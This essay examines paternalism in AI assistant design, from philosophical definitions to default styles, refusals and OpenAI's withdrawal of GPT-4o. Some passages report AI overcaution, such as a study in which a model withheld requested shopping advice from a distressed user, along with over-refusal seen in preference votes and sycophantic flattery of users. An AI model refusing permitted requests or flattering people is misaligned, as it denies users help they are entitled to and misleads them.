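Suppose a developer learns that 60 percent of its users prefer long, warm answers and makes short, plain ones the default anyway. Some users will call that paternalistic. They may make the same complaint when an assistant corrects them or refuses a request, or when its developer withdraws it. In everyday speech the word is an accusation, so people can be tempted to apply it to any decision they dislike. Philosophers mostly try to define paternalism before asking whether it can be justified.

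### Three accounts

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, the American philosopher Gerald Dworkin proposes that one person treats another paternalistically when three conditions hold:

- the act, or failure to act, interferes with the other person's liberty or autonomy;
- that person hasn't consented to it;
- the only reason for it is a belief that it will be good for that person.

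Dworkin finds the first condition the hardest to pin down. Force and lies clearly meet it, and so does withholding information that someone has a right to. But he imagines a father who doubts that one of his children can handle money, and so leaves that child's share to a sibling to spend on the child's behalf. The child had no legal claim to the money, so it is doubtful that the father has interfered with anyone's liberty. An act can meet the second condition even if the person affected doesn't object, since they may not know about it. An act done partly for other people's sake fails the third condition, and Dworkin asks whether the word "only" in that condition is too strong.

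The political philosopher Jonathan Quong thinks an act can be paternalistic without interference. According to Begon's survey *Recent Work on Paternalism*, Quong calls an act paternalistic when someone tries to improve another person's life because of a negative judgement about that person's ability to manage the matter, even with the relevant information. The judgement concerns the person's reasoning, willpower or control of their emotions. In Quong's example, he refuses to lend a friend £50 because he fears the friend will spend it on heroin. The friend is as free as before, but Quong has decided that the friend can't be trusted with the money.

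The American philosopher Seana Shiffrin defines paternalism as substituting your own judgement for someone else's, in a matter that is theirs to decide, because you think yours is better. On this definition, refusing to help someone put up shelves is paternalistic if your reason is that they ought to learn carpentry, but not if you are just busy. Shiffrin doesn't require concern for the person's good, so she would also include a conference guest who interrupts someone's question to phrase it better.

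Cholbi (2016), in *Paternalism and our Rational Powers*, argues that paternalism intrudes on people's reasoning and will rather than on their liberty as such, a view close to Quong's and Shiffrin's. He compares paternalism to cruelty, which people can commit without realising it. A developer could therefore be paternalistic towards users even if nobody at the company thinks users are incompetent.

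Cholbi also holds that consent removes the paternalism, so if a user asks an assistant to challenge her when she is angry, it isn't treating her paternalistically when it does. Some writers use the word more broadly. In *Beneficent Intelligence* (2023), an analysis of how AI systems can help or wrong people, London and Heidari describe software that someone installs before going out drinking, to stop themselves from sending messages they would regret. They call this justified paternalism, although it isn't paternalism by Dworkin's second condition.

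### The man at the bridge

John Stuart Mill imagined a man about to cross an unsafe bridge when there is no time to warn him. Mill thought a bystander may seize the man and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. In Dworkin's version, the man speaks only Japanese, so the bystander can't make him understand the danger.

Soft paternalism, a position that the American philosopher Joel Feinberg developed, allows others to protect people from the harmful results of choices that aren't voluntary, but requires them to leave voluntary choices alone, however dangerous. A soft paternalist would let the man cross the bridge once he understands its condition, while a hard paternalist would sometimes still stop him.

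Feinberg held that ignorance, coercion, emotional disturbance, faulty reasoning or a lack of careful thought can make a choice less than fully voluntary. Hardly any choice is free of all of these, so he treated voluntariness as a matter of degree. The philosopher Richard Arneson objects that soft paternalists then have to attach enormous importance to the line between a choice that is just voluntary enough and one that falls just short.

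The three accounts disagree about the bystander. He acts paternalistically by Dworkin's conditions, since he grabs the man without consent and for the man's own good. He doesn't on Quong's account, because someone who blamelessly lacks information hasn't shown a weakness in choosing. On Shiffrin's account, it depends on whether the bystander distrusts the man's judgement or simply can't consult it.

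The example applies to votes because many objections to them concern voters' ignorance. A tenant who votes for an answer without knowing that its deadline is invented is like the man who hasn't heard about the bridge. Someone who knows that an assistant is flattering them and enjoys it anyway is more like the man who has heard and wants to cross.

London and Heidari work from a similar case. A man deep in conversation on a subway platform steps onto a downtown train, although he wants to go uptown, and his friend drags him off it. They think the friend acted well. On their definition, paternalism is unjustified if any one of the following is true:

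- the person interfering has misjudged the other's goals and values;
- the other person is acting on well-informed, considered values and not out of ignorance;
- there was an opportunity to give them the information and let them choose;
- the interference burdens them more than the risk it averts.

An assistant will often fail this test because it had the chance to explain, and explaining is its job. The friend on the platform had only a second or two before the doors closed, which was too little time to explain.

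### Five decisions

Dworkin's conditions give different results for five things a developer might do:

| Decision | Interferes with liberty or autonomy | Without the user's consent | Only for the user's good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not training toward votes | No | Yes | Depends on the reason |
| Correcting a user's factual error | No | Arguably not, if they asked for help | Usually |
| Refusing a request that endangers others | Slightly, if at all | Yes | No |
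| Making plain answers the default, with a switch | No, if the switch works | Usually | Depends on the reason |
| Withdrawing a model that users love | Usually not | Yes | Depends on the reason |

None of the five clearly meets all three of Dworkin's conditions, so a developer will seldom count as paternalistic under his definition. A developer counts as paternalistic much more easily under Quong's and Shiffrin's accounts, because these depend mainly on the developer's reasons.

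A developer that **doesn't train toward votes** takes nothing away from the voters, who have no more claim to have their votes shape the model than the child had to the inheritance. For Quong and Shiffrin, whether the decision is paternalistic depends on why the developer ignores the votes. It may think that voters can't tell a real legal deadline from an invented one, which is not an insult on Quong's account. It may doubt that a click expresses what a user wants, which questions the evidence rather than the user's judgement. But if it believes that people would choose flattery every time and need protection from their own taste, the decision is paternalistic on both accounts.

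Replying that it owns the model doesn't help the developer much. Quong makes a similar objection to Shiffrin, saying that the £50 is his, so on her account refusing to lend it to a friend shouldn't count as paternalism. Begon answers that the refusal is aimed at what the friend does with his own body, which is the friend's business. Similarly, a company's decision about its own model can be aimed at its users' reading habits, which are the users' business.

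**Correcting a factual error** is the easiest of the five. Suppose the tenant asks for a letter that cites a 14-day rule, and the assistant points out that no such rule exists. The tenant can still send the letter and now knows more about what it will achieve. In his 1972 essay *Paternalism*, Dworkin considers laws that make lenders state their true interest rates. He says that calling this an interference with the borrower's liberty would "stretch a point beyond good sense". Quong doesn't count blameless ignorance as a failing, and Shiffrin regards reasoned persuasion as a way of respecting someone's judgement.

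The philosopher George Tsai disagrees in part. He argues that giving people reasons can be paternalistic when it pre-empts their own thinking, as it might for a chess student who wants to find the mistake alone. Fixing an error silently would be worse. If the assistant rewrote the tenant's letter around another law without mentioning the change, it would be hiding something the tenant had a right to know.

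An honest answer can lose votes because people don't always want the truth. A jeweller who tells a customer that a diamond is glass isn't being paternalistic just because the customer would rather believe it was real. Sellers may owe buyers honesty whatever the buyers prefer. Dworkin regards any lie as wrong unless something outweighs the wrong, and his examples of paternalism include a doctor who hides a fatal illness from a patient to spare the patient's feelings. Someone who thinks assistants should tell anxious users comforting falsehoods for their own good is therefore recommending paternalism.

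A duty not to lie doesn't require an assistant to volunteer every criticism. If a user asks only for a spelling check on a poem, the assistant deceives no one by leaving out comments on the poem's quality. A developer that made the assistant add a page of criticism to help users grow as writers would be doing what Shiffrin objects to in the case of the shelves.

**Refusing a request that endangers others** isn't usually paternalistic on any of the accounts. When a man asks how to track his former girlfriend's phone without her knowledge, the assistant refuses in order to protect her. Whether she is tracked is also not his decision, so the refusal isn't paternalistic on Shiffrin's account either.

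There are two kinds of exception. The first is when the other person accepts the risk. A ban on making cigarettes restricts manufacturers to protect smokers, but Dworkin still calls its basic justification paternalistic because informed smokers consent to the harm. Similarly, if a user asks for a week-long fasting plan for a friend who wants one, refusing would protect the friend from the friend's own choice. The three accounts disagree about the second kind. In one of Shiffrin's examples, a park ranger stops a climber because an accident would devastate the climber's spouse. Shiffrin counts this as paternalism because the decision to climb belongs to the climber. Dworkin's and Quong's definitions exclude it because the ranger is acting for the spouse. The accounts would disagree in the same way about an assistant that, for the sake of the climber's children, refused to plan the climb.

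**Making plain answers the default** is an example of what the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call a nudge. A nudge is a way of presenting choices that predictably changes behaviour without forbidding any option or significantly changing anyone's incentives. They call such policies "libertarian paternalism". Nudges don't meet Dworkin's conditions for paternalism because they don't interfere with anyone, and he thinks "benevolence" would be an equally good name for these policies.

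Quong's and Shiffrin's accounts can still apply. If a developer chooses plain answers because it thinks users are too weak to resist warm ones, and relies on most of them never opening the settings, it has made the sort of judgement Quong describes. It probably hasn't if it chooses them because people can check short answers more quickly. Merely having a default can't be paternalistic, because every assistant needs one.

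The switch also has to keep working. In *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction*, Reani, Zhang and Tian (2026) call it "affective default lock-in" when users ask for a neutral, impersonal style and the model drifts back to warmth. To test for this, they replay the same 100 conversations, each with 100 user messages, to three models under different style instructions, and an AI judge scores every reply for qualities such as empathic language. They put the style instruction in the system prompt, which holds the standing instructions with the most authority. A style that fades even there is unlikely to last when an ordinary user asks for it. A developer could run such a test before claiming that its default leaves people free to choose. If the chosen style wore off after twenty messages, the user would have lost some control over the conversation, and Dworkin's first condition would be closer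 to being met.

**Withdrawing a popular model** may upset people far more than a new default, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o. But strong feelings don't give users a right to the product. A bakery that stops making a favourite cake hasn't interfered with its customers' liberty, unless it had promised to keep making it. On Quong's and Shiffrin's accounts, whether the withdrawal is paternalistic again depends on the reason for it. A company acts paternalistically if it withdraws a model because it thinks users have grown too fond of it and can't see what that is doing to them, but not if it does so because the model is expensive to run, since that reason involves no judgement about users.

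### Who else could supply it

Most of these decisions are refusals to provide something, and a refusal leaves people free to look elsewhere. A pharmacist who won't sell an unproven remedy hasn't stopped anyone from buying it at another pharmacy. But if hers is the only pharmacy within a day's drive, her customers are about as badly off as if the law had banned the remedy.

Users who want long answers can turn to dozens of other assistants, but those who want a particular withdrawn model may have no other source. Only its maker has a copy, unless the company once let people download it. Similarly, if the leading developers all adopt the same limit, together they may make something nearly impossible to get, even though each has only declined to help.

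London and Heidari warn that some online services can become "essential gateways", whose owners can then extract concessions such as personal data. Their concern is coercion, but a refusal also matters more when the user depends on the service. Someone who does most of their writing and research through one assistant can switch in principle, but would lose their saved conversations and have to learn a new product. So whether a refusal meets Dworkin's first condition depends partly on the market, and can change from one year to the next.

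### Care as a reason and care as an excuse

Companies often explain unpopular changes as concern for users. Suppose a developer shortens its assistant's answers to save on computing but says it wants to keep people from relying on AI too much. This isn't paternalism on Dworkin's or Quong's account, because the company isn't trying to benefit the user, or on Shiffrin's, because it isn't overruling anyone's judgement. The same is true of a warning that lawyers add to avoid a lawsuit. London and Heidari distinguish paternalism from exploitation partly by whose benefit a person seeks. A company that presents a saving as concern for well-being may still be misleading its users, and they can object to that.

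Decisions often have several motives. If a developer shortens answers both to reduce overreliance and to save money, the decision isn't paternalistic under Dworkin's "only", which seems too lenient. It is more useful to ask whether the developer would have shortened the answers even if doing so had saved nothing. If so, concern for users was enough to produce the decision, and Quong's and Shiffrin's questions about the developer's opinion of those users become relevant. If not, the concern may have been only an excuse.

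Outsiders can seldom answer that question with confidence, but what a change costs the company is some evidence. A company that limits a feature people love, and loses subscribers as a result, probably believes what it says about their welfare, which also makes its decision more likely to be paternalistic.

### Votes against refusals

Some refusals protect strangers, while others protect users from their own choices. *Adaptive Capitulation* (Lee, 2026), an independent researcher's study of how models answer distressed users, includes a clear example of the second kind. In a scripted conversation, a thirty-year-old says that the day was so hard it felt like dying, that people treat them as past their prime, and that they are the only one without a designer bag. The user asks which luxury item would make them look impressive.

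Anthropic's Claude 4.6 told the user that a designer bag "probably won't fix what's actually bothering you" and gave no shopping advice. In 100 runs of the script, it never recommended a purchase or endorsed the bag as a status symbol. OpenAI's GPT 5.4 did at least one of these in 74 runs and xAI's Grok 4.1 in 98, although most of their replies also said that a bag wouldn't solve the problem. Lee used a setting that minimises random variation, so the 100 runs are closer to one test repeated than to tests with 100 different users.

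A bag endangers nobody, and the user can find shop listings in seconds, so Claude's reply is hardly an interference by Dworkin's conditions. If the reply reflects what Claude's developer intended, it is harder to defend on the other two accounts, because it treats the user as too upset to decide what to buy and answers a different question from the one they asked. A soft paternalist could say that distress made the request less than fully voluntary. But the other two models expressed the concern and still gave the advice, so London and Heidari would ask why Claude didn't do both.

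If this had happened on an arena, the user might well have voted for one of the models that answered. A developer who saw only the vote couldn't distinguish it from the vote of a man who wanted to track his former girlfriend and preferred the model that explained how.

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva and colleagues (2025) analysed seven sets of preference data with software that breaks the differences between answers into features people can describe, such as whether an answer refuses the request. In the Arena data, users tended to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content. When the researchers reversed the labels on the harmful examples before training, the resulting model was 37 percent safer by their measure, and its general performance didn't suffer.

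Reversing those labels overrides the votes, but that alone doesn't make it paternalistic. If a user wanted insults to post about a colleague, the developer is protecting the colleague. If a comedian wanted crude jokes about himself, there is no third party to protect, and the developer may be acting for the comedian's supposed good or for its own reputation. "Toxic" describes the content of an answer, not who would be hurt by it, so the developer's reason can't be inferred from the label alone.

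Voters may also be objecting to the manner of a refusal. Someone who accepts that an assistant won't give out a neighbour's address may still resent three paragraphs on the importance of privacy. An arena could test this by showing some voters a one-sentence refusal and others a lecture, each paired with the same helpful answer. If the lecture lost by much more, the developer would have reason to shorten its refusals and could still keep the limit.

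A developer could learn more from the votes by grouping the refused prompts according to who an answer would have harmed. If an answer would harm nobody, votes against refusing are good evidence that the model refuses too much. If it would harm a third person who hasn't agreed to the risk, users have no authority to accept that risk on the person's behalf, however many of them vote for an answer. If only the user is at risk, as with fasting or a dangerous climb, the votes show that people want the help, and a developer who still refuses for their sake must justify overriding them.

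## Whether overriding users' preferences can be justified

A man asks an assistant for a week-long fasting plan, and it refuses for his own sake. The developer who trained it to refuse doesn't know whether the man fasts every spring under a doctor's supervision or is recovering from an eating disorder. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), a post about the company's rules for its models, an assistant rarely knows a user's full situation or intent. Mill complained that outsiders in general lack this knowledge.

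The developer may know things the man doesn't, such as how often people who asked for similar plans later described fainting. But a pattern across thousands of users is weak evidence about any one of them, and the assistant can often learn more by asking. A pharmacist who doesn't know whether a customer is pregnant asks her before deciding whether to sell her a drug that is risky in pregnancy. So the developer's ignorance of users' circumstances is a good reason to ask about them, but a much weaker reason to give users whatever wins votes.

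### Respect, money and scale

Even if the developer guesses right about him, the man can object that it has treated him as someone who can't run his own life. He has most reason to object if he explains his circumstances and still gets the same refusal.

Many overrides don't insult users in this way, as when an assistant corrects the tenant's 14-day rule. Following votes can also be disrespectful. If a developer trains its assistant to praise every poem because users vote for praise, the developer treats writers as people who can't bear criticism. A developer can therefore respect users without following their votes, but respect is a reason to prefer methods that leave the final decision with them.

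Another objection is that developers make money from users, who can't vote them out as they could a government that restricted people for their own good. OpenAI has promised to optimise its models' answers for the user's benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". It also publishes its rules and has changed some of them after public criticism. But its own staff still approve the final text of the rules and decide which time on the site counts as beneficial.

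Companies make money by pleasing people, so distrust of a company's motives is not a reason for it to follow users' votes rather than override them. A developer that trains its assistant to flatter users may be doing it to sell subscriptions.

A mistaken rule in an AI assistant harms far more people than a strict aunt's bad advice, which affects one family. A rule that is wrong for 1 percent of an assistant's 800 million users is wrong for eight million people, and everyone with the same unusual need gets the same bad answer. But a bad habit that a model learns from votes reaches just as many people. This scale is a reason to favor variety, so that one mistake doesn't reach everyone, and decisions that a developer can easily reverse.

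In *Positive Alignment*, a proposal for AI that helps people live well, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) want many legitimate centres of oversight for this reason. Several of them work at Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic, and they warn against training data that reflect only "the median view of AI researchers in San Francisco". Their remedy depends on communities being able to adapt a model to their own values, which is easier when anyone can download the model than when only its maker can change it.

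### Preferences that nobody has expressed

People who defend overriding users' preferences often say it gives users what they really want. In 2016 the economists Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden criticised a version of this idea that they call preference purification. An economist who purifies preferences blames choices that seem inconsistent on mistakes, works out what the person would have chosen without those mistakes, and treats the result as the person's true preferences.

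Infante and his colleagues argue that this assumes an "inner rational agent", a self whose consistent preferences would guide a person's choices if psychological errors didn't interfere. They see no evidence that people have such a self.

Suppose a cafeteria customer takes cake when the cake is at the front of the counter and fruit when the fruit is. Neither choice has to be a mistake. Even if he had his facts right, reasoned perfectly and never suffered a lapse of attention, he might still feel more like cake when he sees it first. Removing his errors therefore wouldn't reveal which he truly prefers. Someone who wants to purify his preferences would say that at least one choice must be a mistake, because position shouldn't matter. But an adviser who says he truly prefers fruit has probably added their own view about diet.

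A user's preferences about an assistant's style can change with the situation. The same person may enjoy long, warm answers at midnight and want short, plain ones at work. A developer who treats the preference at work as the user's real one is making that choice for the user.

The criticism has much less force against correcting a specific false belief. A tenant who votes for an answer with an invented deadline will probably switch after learning that the deadline is invented, and an observer can predict this without assuming that the tenant has a complete and consistent set of hidden preferences. The woman who regretted her message to her brother expressed that preference herself the next morning, so nobody had to invent it for her. But it conflicts with her earlier preference, and anyone who favors the later one needs a better reason than calling it her true preference. One such reason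 is that she was calmer and better informed by then.

Sugden proposes an alternative in *The Community of Advantage* (2018). He thinks economists too often write as if they were advising a benevolent ruler who decides what is good for people. He would rather address the people themselves, who all have an interest in being able to get what they want and are willing to pay for, whatever that turns out to be. On this view, what matters is the opportunities people have. If O is one set of options and O′ contains all of them and perhaps more, then:

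O ⊆ O′ ⇒ O′ is at least as good for the person as O

The rule doesn't require people to have consistent preferences. The cafeteria customer is better off with both cake and fruit on the counter, even if his choice depends on where they are.

People sometimes want fewer options, which is a difficulty for Sugden's approach. A gambler may ask a casino to ban him, and a user may ask for an assistant that challenges her when she is angry. Sugden thinks such wishes are less common than behavioural economists suppose. His approach can also accommodate some of them, since a service that restricts people at their request is another option they can choose.

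Sugden's view is probably the most promising basis for the complaint about paternalism, but it doesn't support tuning models to win votes. If every developer adopts the style that 60 percent of users prefer, the other 40 percent lose an option, and the size of the majority doesn't make up for that. Someone who agrees with Sugden should want more models and more settings. They should object when a developer withdraws a model people like, and also when it makes all its models write like the winner of an arena.

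### Why a developer can't stay out of it

A developer who corrects a false belief can claim to serve the user's own aim. The tenant wants the deposit back and votes for an answer only because it seems to help. If the developer trains its model to give the real deadline anyway, it overrides the tenant's vote to serve that aim. OpenAI changed its rules in August 2026 to clarify how its assistants should handle false or unsupported premises, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026).

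This justification works only if the developer is right about both the facts and the user's aim. A novelist who wants a character to cite an imaginary law hasn't made a mistake. Where experts disagree, as they do about many diets, a "correction" may just be the developer's side of the argument. The justification also doesn't cover someone who knows an assistant is flattering them and likes it.

A broader argument for overriding is that developers can't be neutral, because they have to make choices that affect the result. Some votes would change if an arena asked "Which answer would you act on?" instead of which answer fits the voter's needs. Someone also has to pick an assistant's default style and decide how much each kind of evidence counts. Arena gives fact-checks 25 percent of the weight in its adjusted score, and ranking by votes alone is also a choice, because it gives them zero. When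 Arena plotted scores at every weight from 0 to 100 percent, most of the models that voters liked best lost points as the weight rose, so judging how good these models are overall requires choosing a weight.

Safety rules involve similar choices. Laukkonen and colleagues point out that refusing to help someone build a bomb is uncontroversial, but a model may help someone run a factory farm more efficiently, which also raises ethical questions. A developer that permits the second request has taken a position on the treatment of animals, whether or not anyone at the company thought about it.

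The argument shows that a developer who follows users' votes is still making a choice, but not that every choice is justified. A shop has to put something at eye level, for example, but that doesn't entitle it to hide the prices.

A developer that follows votes is also responsible for the results. After OpenAI withdrew its flattering update of April 2025, it acknowledged that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers. User demand would have been a poor excuse for the update, because users had only clicked on single replies. OpenAI had decided to use those clicks to train a model that flattered everyone.

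Defenders of votes can reply that choosing to be guided by other people still differs from substituting your own judgement for theirs. A translator makes many decisions in trying to be faithful to a book, but they aren't like the decision to rewrite the ending. This seems right. A developer that follows users' votes and one that overrides them both have to defend what they do, but only the second has to explain why its judgement is better than the users'.

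### What OpenAI and Anthropic have promised

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the October 2025 edition of its public rules, opens with "red-line principles", such as never letting its models facilitate severe harms. The other rules have different levels of authority. Users and the businesses that build on OpenAI's models cannot change the hard rules, which mostly concern catastrophic risks, physical harm and illegal acts. They can change the defaults, which are OpenAI's guess at what people want when they haven't said.

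Some defaults are easier to change than others. A model may infer from the conversation that a user wants a lighter tone, but it should stop being truthful and objective only if the user explicitly asks. OpenAI doesn't want these standards to "quietly drift based on vibes". If a user asks to be insulted for fun, the model should generally do it despite a default against abuse. If someone wants a business plan for a tobacco company, the model should write it without first asking for an ethical justification.

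OpenAI says it doesn't want its models to decide which instructions to obey based on the company's own view of what is good for society. That would put OpenAI in the position of "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". It often revises its rules for models, most recently on 29 October 2026, when it added guidance on subjects including human intent, memory and personalisation (Releasebot, *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, 2026).

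Anthropic relies more on its model's judgement. *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) asks Claude to weigh what users request against their deeper goals, their autonomy and their well-being. It says users have the right to decide matters "within their own life and purview". If a programmer wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can voice its concerns but should still try to fix it that way.

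Anthropic also wants Claude to give weight to users' long-term flourishing "without being paternalistic or dishonest". Claude should avoid flattering people or encouraging them to rely on it more than is good for them. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it "on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, so supplying the code is fine, but the case is different if they have said they want to improve. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about the person having other support too.

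OpenAI and Anthropic both reject flattery and lecturing, and both leave most decisions about a user's own life to the user. They differ more over interests that the user hasn't mentioned. OpenAI lists avoiding sycophancy among its defaults and relies heavily on users to say when they want something else. That protects users from a model's guesses about them, but someone who doesn't notice that a conversation is harming them will never ask for a change. Anthropic's approach, which considers what users would endorse on reflection, could help that person. But users may never have expressed those preferences, so the criticism by Infante and his colleagues applies whenever Claude has to guess them.

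Neither document guarantees how a model will behave. OpenAI says its models don't yet fully follow its rules. When a distressed user asked which designer bag to buy, Claude gave no shopping advice in any of Lee's 100 test runs. That fits poorly with Anthropic's example of the programmer, in which Claude states its concerns and then does what the person asked.

### Well-being as something users can choose

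A developer could also let users decide whether they want an assistant that looks after their long-term interests. Anderson and colleagues propose an optional mode of this kind, in which users choose how far the assistant may challenge them. Users' immediate preferences would remain a reasonable target for coding, summaries and similar work.

They give the example of a user who keeps asking whether another person's ambiguous messages show romantic interest. "They're probably just busy" may be a good answer on any one evening, but repeating it for several weeks can keep the user from facing the likely truth. In the proposed mode, the assistant could point out the pattern, ask whether the user wants a different kind of help, and challenge them more directly only if that seemed necessary. It would explain any disagreement briefly, by referring to the user's stated goals or to the evidence.

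Anderson and colleagues respond to the charge of paternalism by arguing that users choose the mode, know what the developer optimised it for, and can overrule it or switch it off. They concede that some paternalism remains, since a label or a default can still steer people. A mode called "growth", for example, will probably attract people who would ignore the same mode if it were called "criticism". Anderson and colleagues want outsiders to be able to audit the choice of labels and defaults.

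They compare a good assistant to a therapist, a mentor and a parent who refuses a child's requests for candy. The parent is a bad model for this proposal because children can't choose or overrule their parents, whereas an adult who hires a therapist can leave.

The woman who asked for an assistant that challenges her when she is angry may switch that mode off when she most needs it. But if the assistant refused to let her, she would no longer control it. As a compromise, she could decide in advance that turning the mode off takes an hour. Requiring consent also limits how many people the mode can help, since the people flattery harms most may be the least likely to sign up for criticism.

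Laukkonen and colleagues similarly distinguish "consented guidance", in which people authorise a system to help them act on their deeper goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which someone else sets the goals. They compare consented guidance to hiring a lawyer for her better judgement while keeping the final decision. They add that some people will want a system that simply follows instructions, and should be able to have one.

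The proposal doesn't choose between theories of well-being, and describes a good life as a combination of happiness, getting what one wants, goods such as friendship, and the development of one's abilities. A developer would still have to decide what to measure when these conflict. If a student is happier when the assistant writes her essay but learns more when it doesn't, a mode tuned for life satisfaction may treat her differently from one tuned for achievement. Asking her which she wants is the simplest answer, and the one most consistent with the proposal.

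### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, the day it released GPT-5. ChatGPT then had about 700 million weekly users. OpenAI presented the change as a simplification, because GPT-5 would switch automatically between quick answers and longer reasoning, so people no longer had to pick a model from a menu.

Many users protested. Some had built their work around GPT-4o, and others missed its warmth or described losing a friend. About a day later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said subscribers would get it back, and by 12 August it was in the model menu for all paying users. Altman called the sudden removal a mistake and promised plenty of notice if OpenAI ever retired the model.

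In the same week, he wrote that OpenAI didn't want its models to reinforce the delusions of fragile users. He said the company would treat adults like adults, which would sometimes mean pushing back to make sure they were getting what they really wanted. From September, OpenAI also moved some sensitive messages from GPT-4o to a model that reasons before it answers. Subscribers who had chosen GPT-4o complained that ChatGPT didn't tell them which model had replied unless they asked.

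On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model each day, that newer models offered more control over warmth and style, and that it wanted to concentrate on the models most people used. Several families were already suing OpenAI over claims that GPT-4o had encouraged relatives' delusions or suicides, but OpenAI didn't give this as a reason. Going by the reasons OpenAI gave, the withdrawal wasn't paternalistic.

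The 0.1 percent of users who chose GPT-4o each day could be up to about 800,000 people, because ChatGPT had over 800 million weekly users. The figure also understates the model's popularity, because only subscribers had been able to choose it since August. If the figure refers to all users and about one in twenty of them paid, roughly 2 percent of those who could choose GPT-4o did so each day, even though OpenAI had made a different model the default.

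On Sugden's view, these people lost an opportunity, and it doesn't matter that there were few of them. But his argument concerns things people are willing to pay for, and it doesn't require a company to sell at a loss. It implies that before retiring GPT-4o, OpenAI should have looked for a price that covered the cost of running it, including the legal risk. OpenAI has never published that cost, so outsiders can't tell whether users could have afforded such a price.

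Someone who thinks OpenAI was right to protect users can point to its tests. In October 2025 the company reported that clinicians had compared a new version of GPT-5 with GPT-4o in difficult conversations about psychosis, self-harm and emotional dependence. The new version gave 39 to 52 percent fewer undesirable answers. OpenAI ran the comparison itself and chose hard cases, so the figures don't show how often GPT-4o harmed its users. If harm was concentrated among a few vulnerable users, the need to protect them justifies safeguards for them more clearly than it justifies taking the model from everyone.

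The protests don't settle the question either. They show that people were attached to GPT-4o, but people could have been attached to it because it was good for them or because they had come to depend on it in a way that was bad for them. To find out which, OpenAI would have had to ask users how they were doing some months after they lost it.

Anderson and colleagues connect the protests with the complaints about flattery a few months earlier. People objected when the assistant agreed too much and again when it became cold, and a developer that offers only one personality will always disappoint somebody. They think OpenAI should have let users choose a role for the assistant. By 2026 ChatGPT offered settings for warmth and tone, though people who loved GPT-4o said these didn't bring it back.

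### From informing to withdrawing

A developer that wants to protect users can inform them, warn them, change a default, decline a request or withdraw a model. Each option leaves the user less control than the one before, so each needs better evidence to justify it.

A simple calculation shows why. Let h be the share of affected users who need protection, in the sense that they would later be glad of it for good reasons. Let G be how much each of them gains if the measure works, e the share of them for whom it does work, and L the loss to everyone who didn't need it. The measure does more good than harm if:

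h × e × G > (1 − h) × L

which is the same as:

h > L / (L + eG)

Suppose that protection is worth 20 units to someone who needs it. The other numbers here are also invented:

| Measure | Loss to each user who didn't need it (L) | Share of those in need whom it helps (e) | Share who must need it (h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inform | 0.1 | 10% | 5% |
| Warn | 0.5 | 20% | 11% |
| Change a default | 1 | 50% | 9% |
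| Decline | 10 | 80% | 38% |
| Withdraw | 20 | 90% | 53% |

With these numbers, the developer can justify a new default more easily than a warning, because many people ignore warnings and few change their settings. So the least intrusive measure isn't always the easiest to justify. The calculation lets one person's gain offset another's loss and leaves out respect for users' choices. Someone who thinks it is wrong to override an adult's choice, even when it turns out well, should use a larger L for refusals and withdrawals. This objection would make little difference to the figure for informing people.

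To inform the tenant that a deadline doesn't exist, a developer needs evidence that this is true and that it matters to the tenant's goal. The developer doesn't need to show that tenants are bad at making decisions.

A warning is also justified only if the risk is real and users don't already know about it. The man who fasts every spring, for example, has already heard that fasting can be dangerous. People who see too many warnings stop reading them, so the developer should show the warning to a random half of users and test whether it changes what they do.

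Before changing a default, the developer could give each version to a random group and ask both groups a month later which they would rather have. It also has to show that people who want the old style can get it back and keep it. Reani and colleagues found that three models they tested in April 2026 (DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash) didn't fully keep the style they were given. When instructed to be cold and impersonal, all three started out much less warm and human-like than usual, but that difference shrank by between 15 and 28 percent from the first third to the last third of 100-turn conversations. The drift was stronger when the topic was money, medicine or mental health than when it was entertainment. However, the conversations were artificial and the models weren't the newest.

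A developer whose assistant refuses a request for the user's own protection should be able to show that people come to serious harm even when they understand the risk, and that a warning isn't enough. It also needs evidence that refusing prevents harm. For example, if most people who are refused a fasting plan find a worse one on a forum, the refusal has made them less safe. To test this, a developer could have the assistant refuse some users and offer others a shorter, safer fast with a list of symptoms that mean it is time to stop, then ask both groups what they did next.

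To withdraw a model for its users' own good, a developer needs evidence about everyone who uses it, including those it helps. It would have to show that the harm is serious, that the model causes the harm rather than attracting people who were already troubled, and that safeguards for the people at risk have failed. If it has good reason to believe all this and the danger isn't urgent, it could withdraw the model from users in stages, in random order, so that for a few months some would have lost it while similar users still had it. If those who lost it were sleeping better and seeing more of their friends than those who still had it, the developer would have a strong case for finishing the withdrawal. If they were lonelier and no safer, it should give the model back.
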